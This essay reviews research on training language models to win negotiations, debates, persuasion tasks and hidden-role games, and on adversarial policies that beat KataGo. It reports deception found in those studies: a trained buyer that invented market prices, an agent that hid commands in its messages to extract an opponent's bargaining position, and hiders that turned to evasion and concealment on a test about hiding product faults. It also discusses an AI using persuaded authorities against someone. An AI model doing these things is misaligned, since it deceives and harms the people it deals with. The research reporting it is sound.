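The zero-sum version of the game may be part of the problem. In it, a deal that gives one player 10 points and the other 6 is worth +4 to the first and −4 to the second, while failing to agree is worth 0 to both. A player who knew the other's values should therefore refuse any deal that gives them fewer points than the other player. Players would then agree only to ties, except by mistake, which leaves little to negotiate about. In a real negotiation both sides can gain, so this failure is weak evidence about how much training would help there.

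The two experiments also gave different results on honesty. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check messages for false claims about values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. In the original game, the share of messages with such a problem fell from 27% to 6% over training. This count includes mistakes as well as lies, though, and the untrained GPT-3.5 made a lot of mistakes.

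### Training small models to hold out for a better deal

More recent models can already follow the rules, so training can focus on the bargaining itself. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) trained a separate copy of a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, for each of six tasks. The tasks were the game with books, hats and balls, dividing camping supplies, haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing a job package, scheduling a meeting, and buying from a seller in an online marketplace.

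In the marketplace, the reward was the share of the available gain that the buyer captured:

(b − p)/(b − s),

where b is the buyer's limit, s the seller's floor and p the price. A buyer who paid 65 for the bicycle would score 35/40, or 0.875. The untrained model averaged 0.174, as if it had paid about 93. After training, it averaged 0.838, as if it had paid between 66 and 67.

That was the largest improvement among the six tasks. In the game with books, hats and balls, the score rose only from 0.583 to 0.656. The average across all six rose from 0.389 to 0.619, level with GPT-5.1, a much larger model. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 without any of this training, so a more capable general model can still bargain better than a small specialist.

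Much of the change in the marketplace was in how the model opened. Before training, its first offer averaged 96% of its limit (the most it was willing to pay), and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or its budget. After training, its first offer averaged 36% of the limit, and it almost never revealed the limit. In the second-hand task, one item was listed at $275 and the buyer had a target of $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

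The trained buyer in that task also cited market prices to justify its offers, although it had no information about what similar items cost. Hua and colleagues report that it made up some of these prices, which they treat as a flaw. But the reward depended only on the final price, so the buyer got the same reward for a made-up comparison as for an honest argument that led to the same price.

They also tested whether it helps a model to think explicitly about its opponent. Asking the untrained model to write down what the other side wanted and would do next lowered its average score over four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on GPT-5.2's examples of such reasoning raised the average to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on examples without the reasoning. Among the trained models, those better at predicting the opponent's next move got better deals, but those better at guessing the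 opponent's preferences did not. This fits the bicycle example, where the buyer can know the seller's floor and still misjudge whether the seller will accept 65. But this is only a correlation, and something else may have improved both prediction and bargaining.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained models as sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. They tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good it was, and −0.3 for no deal.

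The models with 12 and 31 billion parameters had the best results, and both learned to open with an ambitious proposal. The 12-billion model improved from 0.525 to 0.601, well above Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra when they played the seller, although it had already matched them before training. The 31-billion model named specific terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation. Those openings would have earned it 0.757 if the buyer had accepted them, but the final deals were worth about 0.135 less.

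Tabacof and Joglekar mention earlier findings that language models playing the buyer tend to favour the first proposal they receive. An ambitious opening offer may work partly because of that habit, and might not work as well on people. The scoring also ranked failing to reach a deal below the worst possible contract, so the sellers had no reason to learn when to walk away, which a real seller with other customers needs to know.

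Both of these recent experiments measured bargaining between AI systems, so their results may not hold for bargaining with people. The Facebook program looked far stronger against another program than against people.

### Can instructions do the same job?

Hua and colleagues think the untrained model bargains poorly because it acts like a pleasant assistant, sharing information freely and eager to agree. If they are right, some of the training changed how the model tends to behave more than what it is able to do. For example, a model that reveals its budget in its first message may already be able to withhold it.

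An international competition gives some idea of how much instructions can do without training. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer.

Another model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Agents with warm instructions were friendlier and more sympathetic, and they reached more deals. They also earned more points overall in the rental and job negotiations, which had several issues to trade off. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than cold agents did. Agents with dominant instructions got more out of their deals, but the total for the two sides to share was smaller. Dominance had no significant effect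 on how often agents reached a deal. The two traits weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the instructions could explain some of these results.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position. It then pressed for better terms whenever an offer fell short of what it knew the opponent could accept. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The best all-round agent planned carefully before each negotiation and guarded its plans against this sort of attack. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for opponents' satisfaction.

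All these agents ran on one model, so the differences between them came from the instructions. Instructions can therefore improve a model's bargaining a good deal without special training, at least against other models. It's not clear how well this would carry over to bargaining with people, since hidden commands don't work on them. People negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, but Vaccaro and colleagues used those negotiations to compare how people and AI systems assessed them, and don't report which side got the better deals.

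Instructions have limits too. Hua and colleagues' small model did worse when asked to reason about its opponent, until they trained it to do so. In the second-hand task, reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing because the untrained model so rarely made a low opening offer that there was almost nothing to reward. It first had to learn from examples. The model may have lacked the skill or only the habit, and the experiment can't show which.

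### How a lawsuit differs from a negotiation

A lawyer can win without the other side's agreement, because a judge or jury hears both sides and the decision binds the loser, even if the loser is still unconvinced. Most courts also make it harder to win by hiding facts or lying. In many countries, each side has to hand over relevant evidence, witnesses who lie can go to prison, and lawyers who mislead the court can lose their licence. A made-up market price that fools a seller in a chat could ruin a case in court once the other side's lawyer checks it.

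But most disputes involve bargaining as well, because the parties can settle. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for 100, both sides think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side 10. The plaintiff expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose 50 + 10 = 60. Both would do better with any settlement between 40 and 60. If the plaintiff then hires an advocate who raises the chance of winning to 70%, and the defendant realises this, the range rises to 60–80. The advocate has got more money out of the defendant by persuading them only that a judge would probably side with the plaintiff.

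Several groups have built simulated courts in which language models play the lawyers. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes AgentCourt, where opposing lawyer agents build up legal knowledge by arguing with each other. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), each lawyer looks up relevant material before speaking, and an evaluator then scores the speech and explains how to improve it.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates the five main stages of a Chinese trial. In many scenarios, legal experts rated the agents' responses above those of the judges and lawyers in the real trials. However, the agents never argued against those lawyers, so the ratings don't show whether the agents' arguments would hold up against an opponent looking for flaws.

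Other simulations have different aims. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) imitates the questions that individual US Supreme Court justices would ask, so that human lawyers can practise. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) covers disputes between private parties, and notes that most earlier work simulated criminal trials, where the rules about evidence and the facts in dispute are easier to define. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such simulations can capture how civil litigation unfolds.

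None of these projects tested a trained AI advocate against a human lawyer before an independent judge, so there seems to be no direct evidence that AI can win lawsuits against people.

### Training models to win debates

Debate is the closest thing to litigation that researchers have measured. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge says how likely each answer is to be right. AI safety researchers are interested in debate because it might help people supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. If one model argues for a false answer, the other has an incentive to show that the answer is false.

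*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures a model's win rate, which is how often it beats other models in a tournament, and judge accuracy, which is how often the judge gives the correct answer a probability above 50% when a model debates a copy of itself. The finding in the title is encouraging for courts as well as AI safety, because it means making advocates better at winning can also help the judge find the truth.

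This depends on the advocates being well matched, though. The judge accuracy figures come from debates between copies of one model, so both sides know the same tricks. A lawsuit in which only one side has a highly trained AI advocate would be more like a tournament match between unequal models. The stronger model might well win some of those cases while arguing the wrong side, even if the judge is accurate when the sides are equal.

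### Can AI out-persuade expert humans?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI systems with skilled people. In the first three studies, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The AI systems were ordinary frontier models instructed to persuade by giving information.

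The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included professional charity canvassers and ordinary people who had done well in a persuasion tournament. The shifts in the table are relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics.

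| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | How much further AI shifted people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the AI still did better by about 4 points.

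When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it sent 294 words within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 in each conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing false claims.

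So AI's advantage here seems to come mainly from quantity, and it would probably shrink in court. The AI and the debaters never argued with each other, and nobody answered the AI's claims. A judge also hears from an opposing lawyer who is paid to find false claims, and courts often limit how much each side can write and how long it can speak. The experiment's rules may also have held back the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

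In a fourth study, which used real money, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also couldn't detect an effect on a new donation from either AI or the human persuaders. They note that people might do better than those tested if they were experienced negotiators, spoke face to face, or already had the listener's trust.

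### Is a persuaded listener the same as a beaten opponent?

The people in these experiments weren't trying to resist persuasion. They had volunteered for a paid conversation, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound. A judge is similar in one way, because listening to both sides is part of the job. But the seller of the bicycle loses money by being persuaded, and can leave.

Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But disagreeing about a policy is much weaker than being determined to stop someone, and people who have something to lose are harder to persuade. Many of the people who bargained with Facebook's program accepted no points rather than give in to it. Cicero was less persuasive than human players when its rivals knew that a program was in the game. The volunteer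 who reviewed the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code rejected it despite pressure from several invented people.

A determined opponent also has time to reconsider, and most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months. Time to reconsider helps only if the person can reverse the decision. Someone who signs a contract or hands over a password may regret it the next day, when it is too late.

In litigation, though, a party can beat a determined opponent without persuading them, because only the judge has to be persuaded. Other people with authority can also be persuaded to act against someone. A manager can overrule a suspicious employee, and a bank can freeze the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong. An AI that is good at persuading people with no strong view of their own could use them against someone it could never persuade. The experiments on persuasion are more relevant to that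 danger than to direct attempts to persuade a determined opponent, but they covered only opinions and small donations, and the listeners heard just one side.

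## Does training to win at one contest make a model better at others?

Hua and colleagues found that training a model on one of their bargaining tasks helped it most with tasks that had a similar structure. When training on one task improves performance on another, researchers call it *transfer*. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike and far if they aren't. The argument for worrying about approved contests depends on transfer. Developers don't set out to train a model to pursue a harmful goal while people try to stop it, so the model would have to learn that skill from other contests.

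To test for transfer, researchers train a model on some games and then have it play *held-out games*, which weren't in its training. They compare its results with those of a copy that didn't get this training. An untrained language model often loses because it makes illegal moves or puts its answer in the wrong format, and practice at almost any game fixes that. A fairer comparison is with a copy that has learned to follow the rules but hasn't practised winning, or one that has trained for just as long on something other than contests. Researchers also need to change the opponent, since a model may have learned only the habits of the one it trained against.

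### Larger versions of the same game

In a matrix game, one player picks a row of a table while the other picks a column, and the number where they meet is what the column player pays the row player. Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game with three rows and three columns. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a language model tables of random numbers and asked how often each player should choose each option. They scored the answers by exploitability:

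(max(Aq) − min(pA)) / 2R.

Here A is the table, and p and q are the probabilities the model gives the rows and columns. max(Aq) is the most a row player could win against q, and min(pA) is what the row player would win by playing p against the best reply. R is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in the table.

Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player should show heads half the time. If the model's answer does this for the column player but has the row player show heads 70% of the time, a column player who always shows tails wins 0.4 a game on average. R is 2, so the exploitability is 0.4/4 = 0.10. Nie and colleagues counted anything below 0.10 as a success, so this answer just fails.

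The model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored perfectly on textbook games it could recognise by name. It succeeded 34% of the time on anonymous 2×2 tables and 2% of the time on 5×5 ones. Nie and colleagues then trained it on 2×2 and 3×3 tables, using correct answers from a solver. Its success rate on tables it had never seen rose to 61% at 5×5, 50% at 6×6 and 32% at 7×7. Those figures count the best of four attempts. With one attempt, the rates were 33%, 23% and 12%, still a clear improvement on the model before this training, which had scored zero at 5×5 and 7×7.

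A model can learn a method on small games and apply it to somewhat larger ones. Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding options that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved 95% of these because it had learned to discard bad options, but it solved only 1% of ordinary 12×12 games, where it had to balance a dozen good ones.

None of this training involved an opponent. Nie and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for low exploitability without showing it the answers, which is closer to learning by playing. This worked less well and much less reliably, with three runs reaching 58%, 40% and 14% at 5×5.

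### New games of the same kind

The most thorough test of transfer between contests uses hidden-role games, in which a few players conceal who they are and the rest try to find them. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on three of these games.

In Werewolves, two werewolves kill a player each night, and every day the group votes to execute someone. One villager, the Seer, can check one player's identity each night. In Undercover, most players share a secret word and two have a slightly different one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that everyone else is trying to guess.

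The held-out games were Spyfall, where a spy has to talk about a location without knowing what it is; Resistance, where spies sabotage missions; and Chameleon, where one player has to give a clue to a secret word without knowing it.

The training worked like this:

1. The model learned to imitate the turns of three stronger models, taken from 292 games that those models had won.
2. It then took one seat in a new game. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model filled the other seats on its team, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side.
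3. It played each starting position eight times. He and colleagues compared every result with the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation, and adjusted the model accordingly.
4. It repeated this for 180 rounds, with 36 starting positions in each.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to surprising results. If the model wins two of eight games from some position, each win counts for about +1.7 and each loss for about −0.6. If it wins six of eight, each win counts for only about +0.6.

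The table gives win rates against Gemma-3-27B.

| Model | Games | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Held-out | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Held-out | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Held-out | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

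Imitating winners greatly improved the 4-billion-parameter model's play on the trained games but had almost no effect on the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning then added 24 points on the trained games and 15 on the held-out ones, so practising to win seems to have taught the model something that imitation had not. Advice alone helped much less. With a strategy guide from GPT-5 for each game, the untrained model's win rate rose to about 42% on the trained games and 43% on the held-out ones.

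The 15-point gain is probably too high, though, because He and colleagues reported the main run at the point where it did best on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, it reached 51.4% on those games after 60 rounds and then fell to 38.1% by round 180, slightly below where it had started. They also did ten runs with half as many games per round, and all ten ended above the imitation-trained model, by six points on average. Every run produced a large gain on the trained games, but gains on new games were small and varied a lot between runs.

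Too much training also undid the transfer. Between rounds 180 and 240 of the main run, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on trained games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on held-out games, so a developer who looked only at the trained games would have missed the decline. Spies in Resistance went from winning 52 of 60 games to winning 27, partly because they often no longer sabotaged missions. In one game of Chameleon, the model wrote "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

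Teamwork accounted for most of what carried over to the new games. After 180 rounds, players on the majority side voted for a hidden player 82% of the time in the games they had trained on, up from 63% after imitation, and 64% of the time in the new games, up from 47%. In Werewolves, the Seer more often revealed what it had learned, and the villagers voted as a block.

They sometimes did so crudely. In one game, the Seer said it was suspicious that two players were pushing to target a villager called Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the speech nearly word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf.

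### Hunting a hidden player and being one

He and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against in training. The table combines the results from all six games and splits them by role.

| Role | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting the hidden players | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
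| Hunting the hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Hunters kept their gains against the new opponent, but hiders kept none. This is probably because hunters win largely by sharing information with their own team, which they can do whoever the opponent is, while hiders have to fool the other side, and what fools one model may not fool another. Since the trained model played the whole team in these tests, the hunters' skill might also shrink if their teammates were different models.

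Imitation did improve the hiders' results against the new opponent, from 26.7% to 37.5%. The models they imitated had played against nine different opponents, whereas reinforcement learning used only Gemma-3-27B. He and colleagues suggest that models may need more varied opponents to learn deception that transfers. If they are right, the hiders' lack of improvement from reinforcement learning reflects this particular training rather than a general limit. No people played in any of these games, so the results don't show whether the skills work on humans.

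The training also changed how the model deceived. After reinforcement learning, hiders said things they knew were false in 8% of their speeches, down from 13%, but accused players they knew were innocent in 34%, up from 22%. The other players can check a false statement against the record of the game more easily than they can refute a suspicion.

A similar shift appeared outside the games. He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a test in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Across 290 conversations, the untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62% and was truthful in 16%. Imitation training lowered the first figure to 47% and raised the second to 26%. Reinforcement learning then cut outright falsehoods to 31% after 240 rounds, but partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations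 didn't change significantly.

So the model became less likely to say something false but no more likely to tell the customer about the fault. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the customer and judged the answers, so the percentages are useful for comparing versions of the model but not for estimating how often it would mislead real people. Still, this change in disposition carried over to a setting quite unlike a party game, while the hiders' new skill did not help even against a new opponent.

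### Other kinds of contest

In another test, He and colleagues entered their models in a tournament of 17 games of five kinds. The 4-billion-parameter model's rating rose by 42 Elo points after reinforcement learning, but the gain came from hidden-role games, which resemble one another closely. Ratings in bluffing games and games of social strategy didn't change significantly. The smallest and largest models also improved at bargaining, which is this experiment's best evidence of transfer to a different kind of contest.

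In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple trading game, rewarding them only for winning. Training on one game helped most with similar games that the models had not trained on. For example, in matches between models that had each trained on a single game, the poker-trained model won 92% of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling.

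The model trained on all three games raised its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%, measured over those games and three held-out ones. It started as a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model with no game training averaged 57.6%. At Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2% of its games and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%, so the base model was probably failing to play properly rather than playing badly. A better measure of what competition added is the game-trained model's lead over the instruction-tuned one, which was between 2 and 9 percentage points on each of the three held-out games.

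The two groups disagree about whether a model should train against itself or a fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues found that self-play worked better, because a model facing a fixed opponent learned to exploit it and then stopped improving. He and colleagues found that training against a fixed opponent was more stable. Their self-play model reached 42.8% on the held-out games and then began producing endless text. The games He and colleagues used had more players and teams, which may explain the difference.

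It isn't clear that a model needs an opponent to get better at contests. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a competitive word game with a cooperative one. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. In the cooperative game, a speaker describes an object one feature at a time, and a listener tries to pick it out of a list as quickly as possible. Both games reward a player for predicting how the other will interpret a message. The training method also adjusted each update for how the other player was likely to learn in response.

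Wang and colleagues then tested the models on seven unfamiliar tasks from game theory, including an auction and a game about dividing money. Llama-3-8B averaged 51.9 before training, 59.1 after training on the competitive game, 59.3 after the cooperative one and 60.1 after both. Qwen3-14B also scored about the same after either game. If cooperative games teach prediction as well as competitive ones do, leaving contests out of training wouldn't remove this part of adversarial skill.

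Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. Llama's auction score dropped from 28.9 to 13.3 after training on both games, so practice at predicting another player made it worse at one of the more obviously competitive tasks.

### Mathematics

The most surprising claim is that training on games makes models better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested their models before and after training on the three games, using six tests of mathematics and two of science and general knowledge.

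| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The training contained no mathematics problems. Training on poker alone, in a version with three cards, took Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, which accounts for most of its improvement. Liu and colleagues think that the model learned general habits of reasoning. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can work out the results of folding and calling and compare them, and going through the cases in this way also solves many equations. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models reasoned case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the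 games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions.

Shao and others reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some models, notably Qwen models, get better at mathematics even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If such a model improves at other tasks after training on a game, the training may simply have made it more likely to use an ability it already had, in which case the game would hardly matter.

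Liu and colleagues answered this objection by training a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. That is some evidence against the objection, but a run that collapsed can't show what stable training with meaningless rewards would have done. A better control would be to keep the same games but pick the winner by coin toss. The 8-point gain for OctoThinker, a model built from Llama, suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But the two models that had already learned to answer questions gained only 1 or 2 points, as one would expect if games mainly draw out abilities that base models don't yet use.

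The effect was also smaller when other researchers measured it. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the same eight tests, the model's average score rose from 33.1 to 37.5 after training, a gain of about 4 points instead of 10. Half of that gain came from a single test, and the model got worse on another.

Feng and colleagues thought that winning was too blunt a reward, because a model can win with rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". They replaced the usual learning signal for a game, A, with

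Aφ + 0.2ψ.

GPT-4 scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 1 for how abstract it was (φ) and from −1 to 1 for whether it developed over the game (ψ). A win with A = 0.6 counts in full if the model listed the cases and calculated expected values, because φ is then 1. If the reasoning was entirely about kings and queens, φ is 0 and the win itself has no effect on training.

This raised the average on the eight tests to 43.3. Some of the individual gains are smaller than they sound. The score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, doubled from 10% to 20%, but the AIME has 30 questions a year, so that is three more correct answers. And because GPT-4 was now rewarding good reasoning directly, the improvement is weaker evidence of what a model learns from trying to win.

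*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of the reasoning. The researchers had a language model invent 26 new two-player games. They checked each game by having a different model write it again from its description and comparing the results. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games and the three from SPIRAL against itself. Smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning and then played against themselves.

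Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it was trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning in games. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Imitating the same stronger model on ordinary reasoning problems instead gave 60.8. Imitating only its game moves, without the reasoning, gave 28.8, far worse than no training. Most of the benefit therefore came from copying the stronger model's reasoning, and it mattered little whether that reasoning was about a game. For one other model, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than games by almost 6 points.

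Training on more families of games also raised the average, from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, when the number of example games was held fixed. A developer who wanted broad transfer would therefore train on many contests at once.

Training on contests therefore does make some models better at mathematics, but it does so by teaching careful reasoning, which would help a model with almost anything, including planning against an opponent. Models can also learn careful reasoning in other ways, and getting better at algebra doesn't show that a model has got better at overcoming people.

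### Chess lessons and schoolchildren

In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled the available studies of chess lessons in schools and found modest gains in children's mathematics and other abilities. Hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, though, so the gains may have come from the novelty or the extra attention.

A large English trial, which the Education Endowment Foundation published the same year, randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to give pupils about 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who took them were no better at mathematics than the others.

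Children and language models differ too much for the trial to predict what a model will learn. A model can play far more games than a child, and a base model that hasn't yet learned to write out its reasoning can improve easily by learning to do so. But the trial does show why the choice of comparison matters when measuring transfer. The early chess studies looked promising partly because of what they compared the players with, and the same is true of gains measured against the base model that won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice.

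## Does the skill survive opponents who change their approach?

Most of the results so far are win rates against a few particular opponents. An Elo rating seems to offer more, because it predicts how players will do against people they have never met. A player who is D points ahead should score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%.

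These predictions work only if players can be ranked in a single order of strength, so that anyone who beats B also beats the players B beats. Suppose A scores 91% against B, B scores 91% against C, and C scores 91% against A. The first two results suggest that A is 800 points above C and should score 99% against C, but A scores 9%. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, which wrongly predicts a score of 50% for every match.

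The ratings also depend on who plays whom. If B and C never meet, C ends up on top, 400 points above A and 800 above B. If A and C never meet, C ends up at the bottom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when players' strengths don't form a suitable ranking, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets. A high rating therefore shows that a program does well against the opponents it has faced, but a new kind of opponent may do much better against it.

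Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that this problem should fade in games like Go as players improve, because the players come closer to forming a ladder in which each one beats everyone below. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that other researchers had found exceptions among Go programs and even in records of human chess.

### Losing to an opponent that won't stand up

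Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such exceptions in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained new opponents, which they called *adversarial policies*, solely to beat simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues took a runner that had trained for at least 680 million time steps, stopped it from learning further, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but fell over and lay in contorted positions that made the runner play badly.

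The researchers then replaced the runner's view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner won 99% of these games, so the new blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough. The new blocker must have found specific positions that confused the runner.

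In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The tactic worked less well on two other victims.

Training the victims further against an adversary protected them from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victims.

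These robots moved much less well than people do, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very good.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead much as AlphaZero does.

The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary won. Unlike AlphaZero, which plans as if it were playing a copy of itself, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

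A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo did so because it wrongly evaluated its position as far ahead. The adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost every game.

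Researchers ran the attack again on a repaired version of the Go program KataGo and got a very different adversary. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search tries per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million tries per move, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

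The adversary is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best players in the world. Wang, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attack works like this:

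1. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the remaining points next to the ring and captures the whole thing, which usually decides the game.

An amateur playing KataGo's side would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before it loses the ring.

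David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested that its network learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five positions that KataGo could still have won and let it run a billion search steps in each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program on an online Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

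Other people have since used the idea against several Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's replies even when playing other programs, whereas a person who understood the trick could adjust.

### Three attempts to fix it

The flaw looks easy to repair, because a person can explain it to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

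- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the attack was under way.
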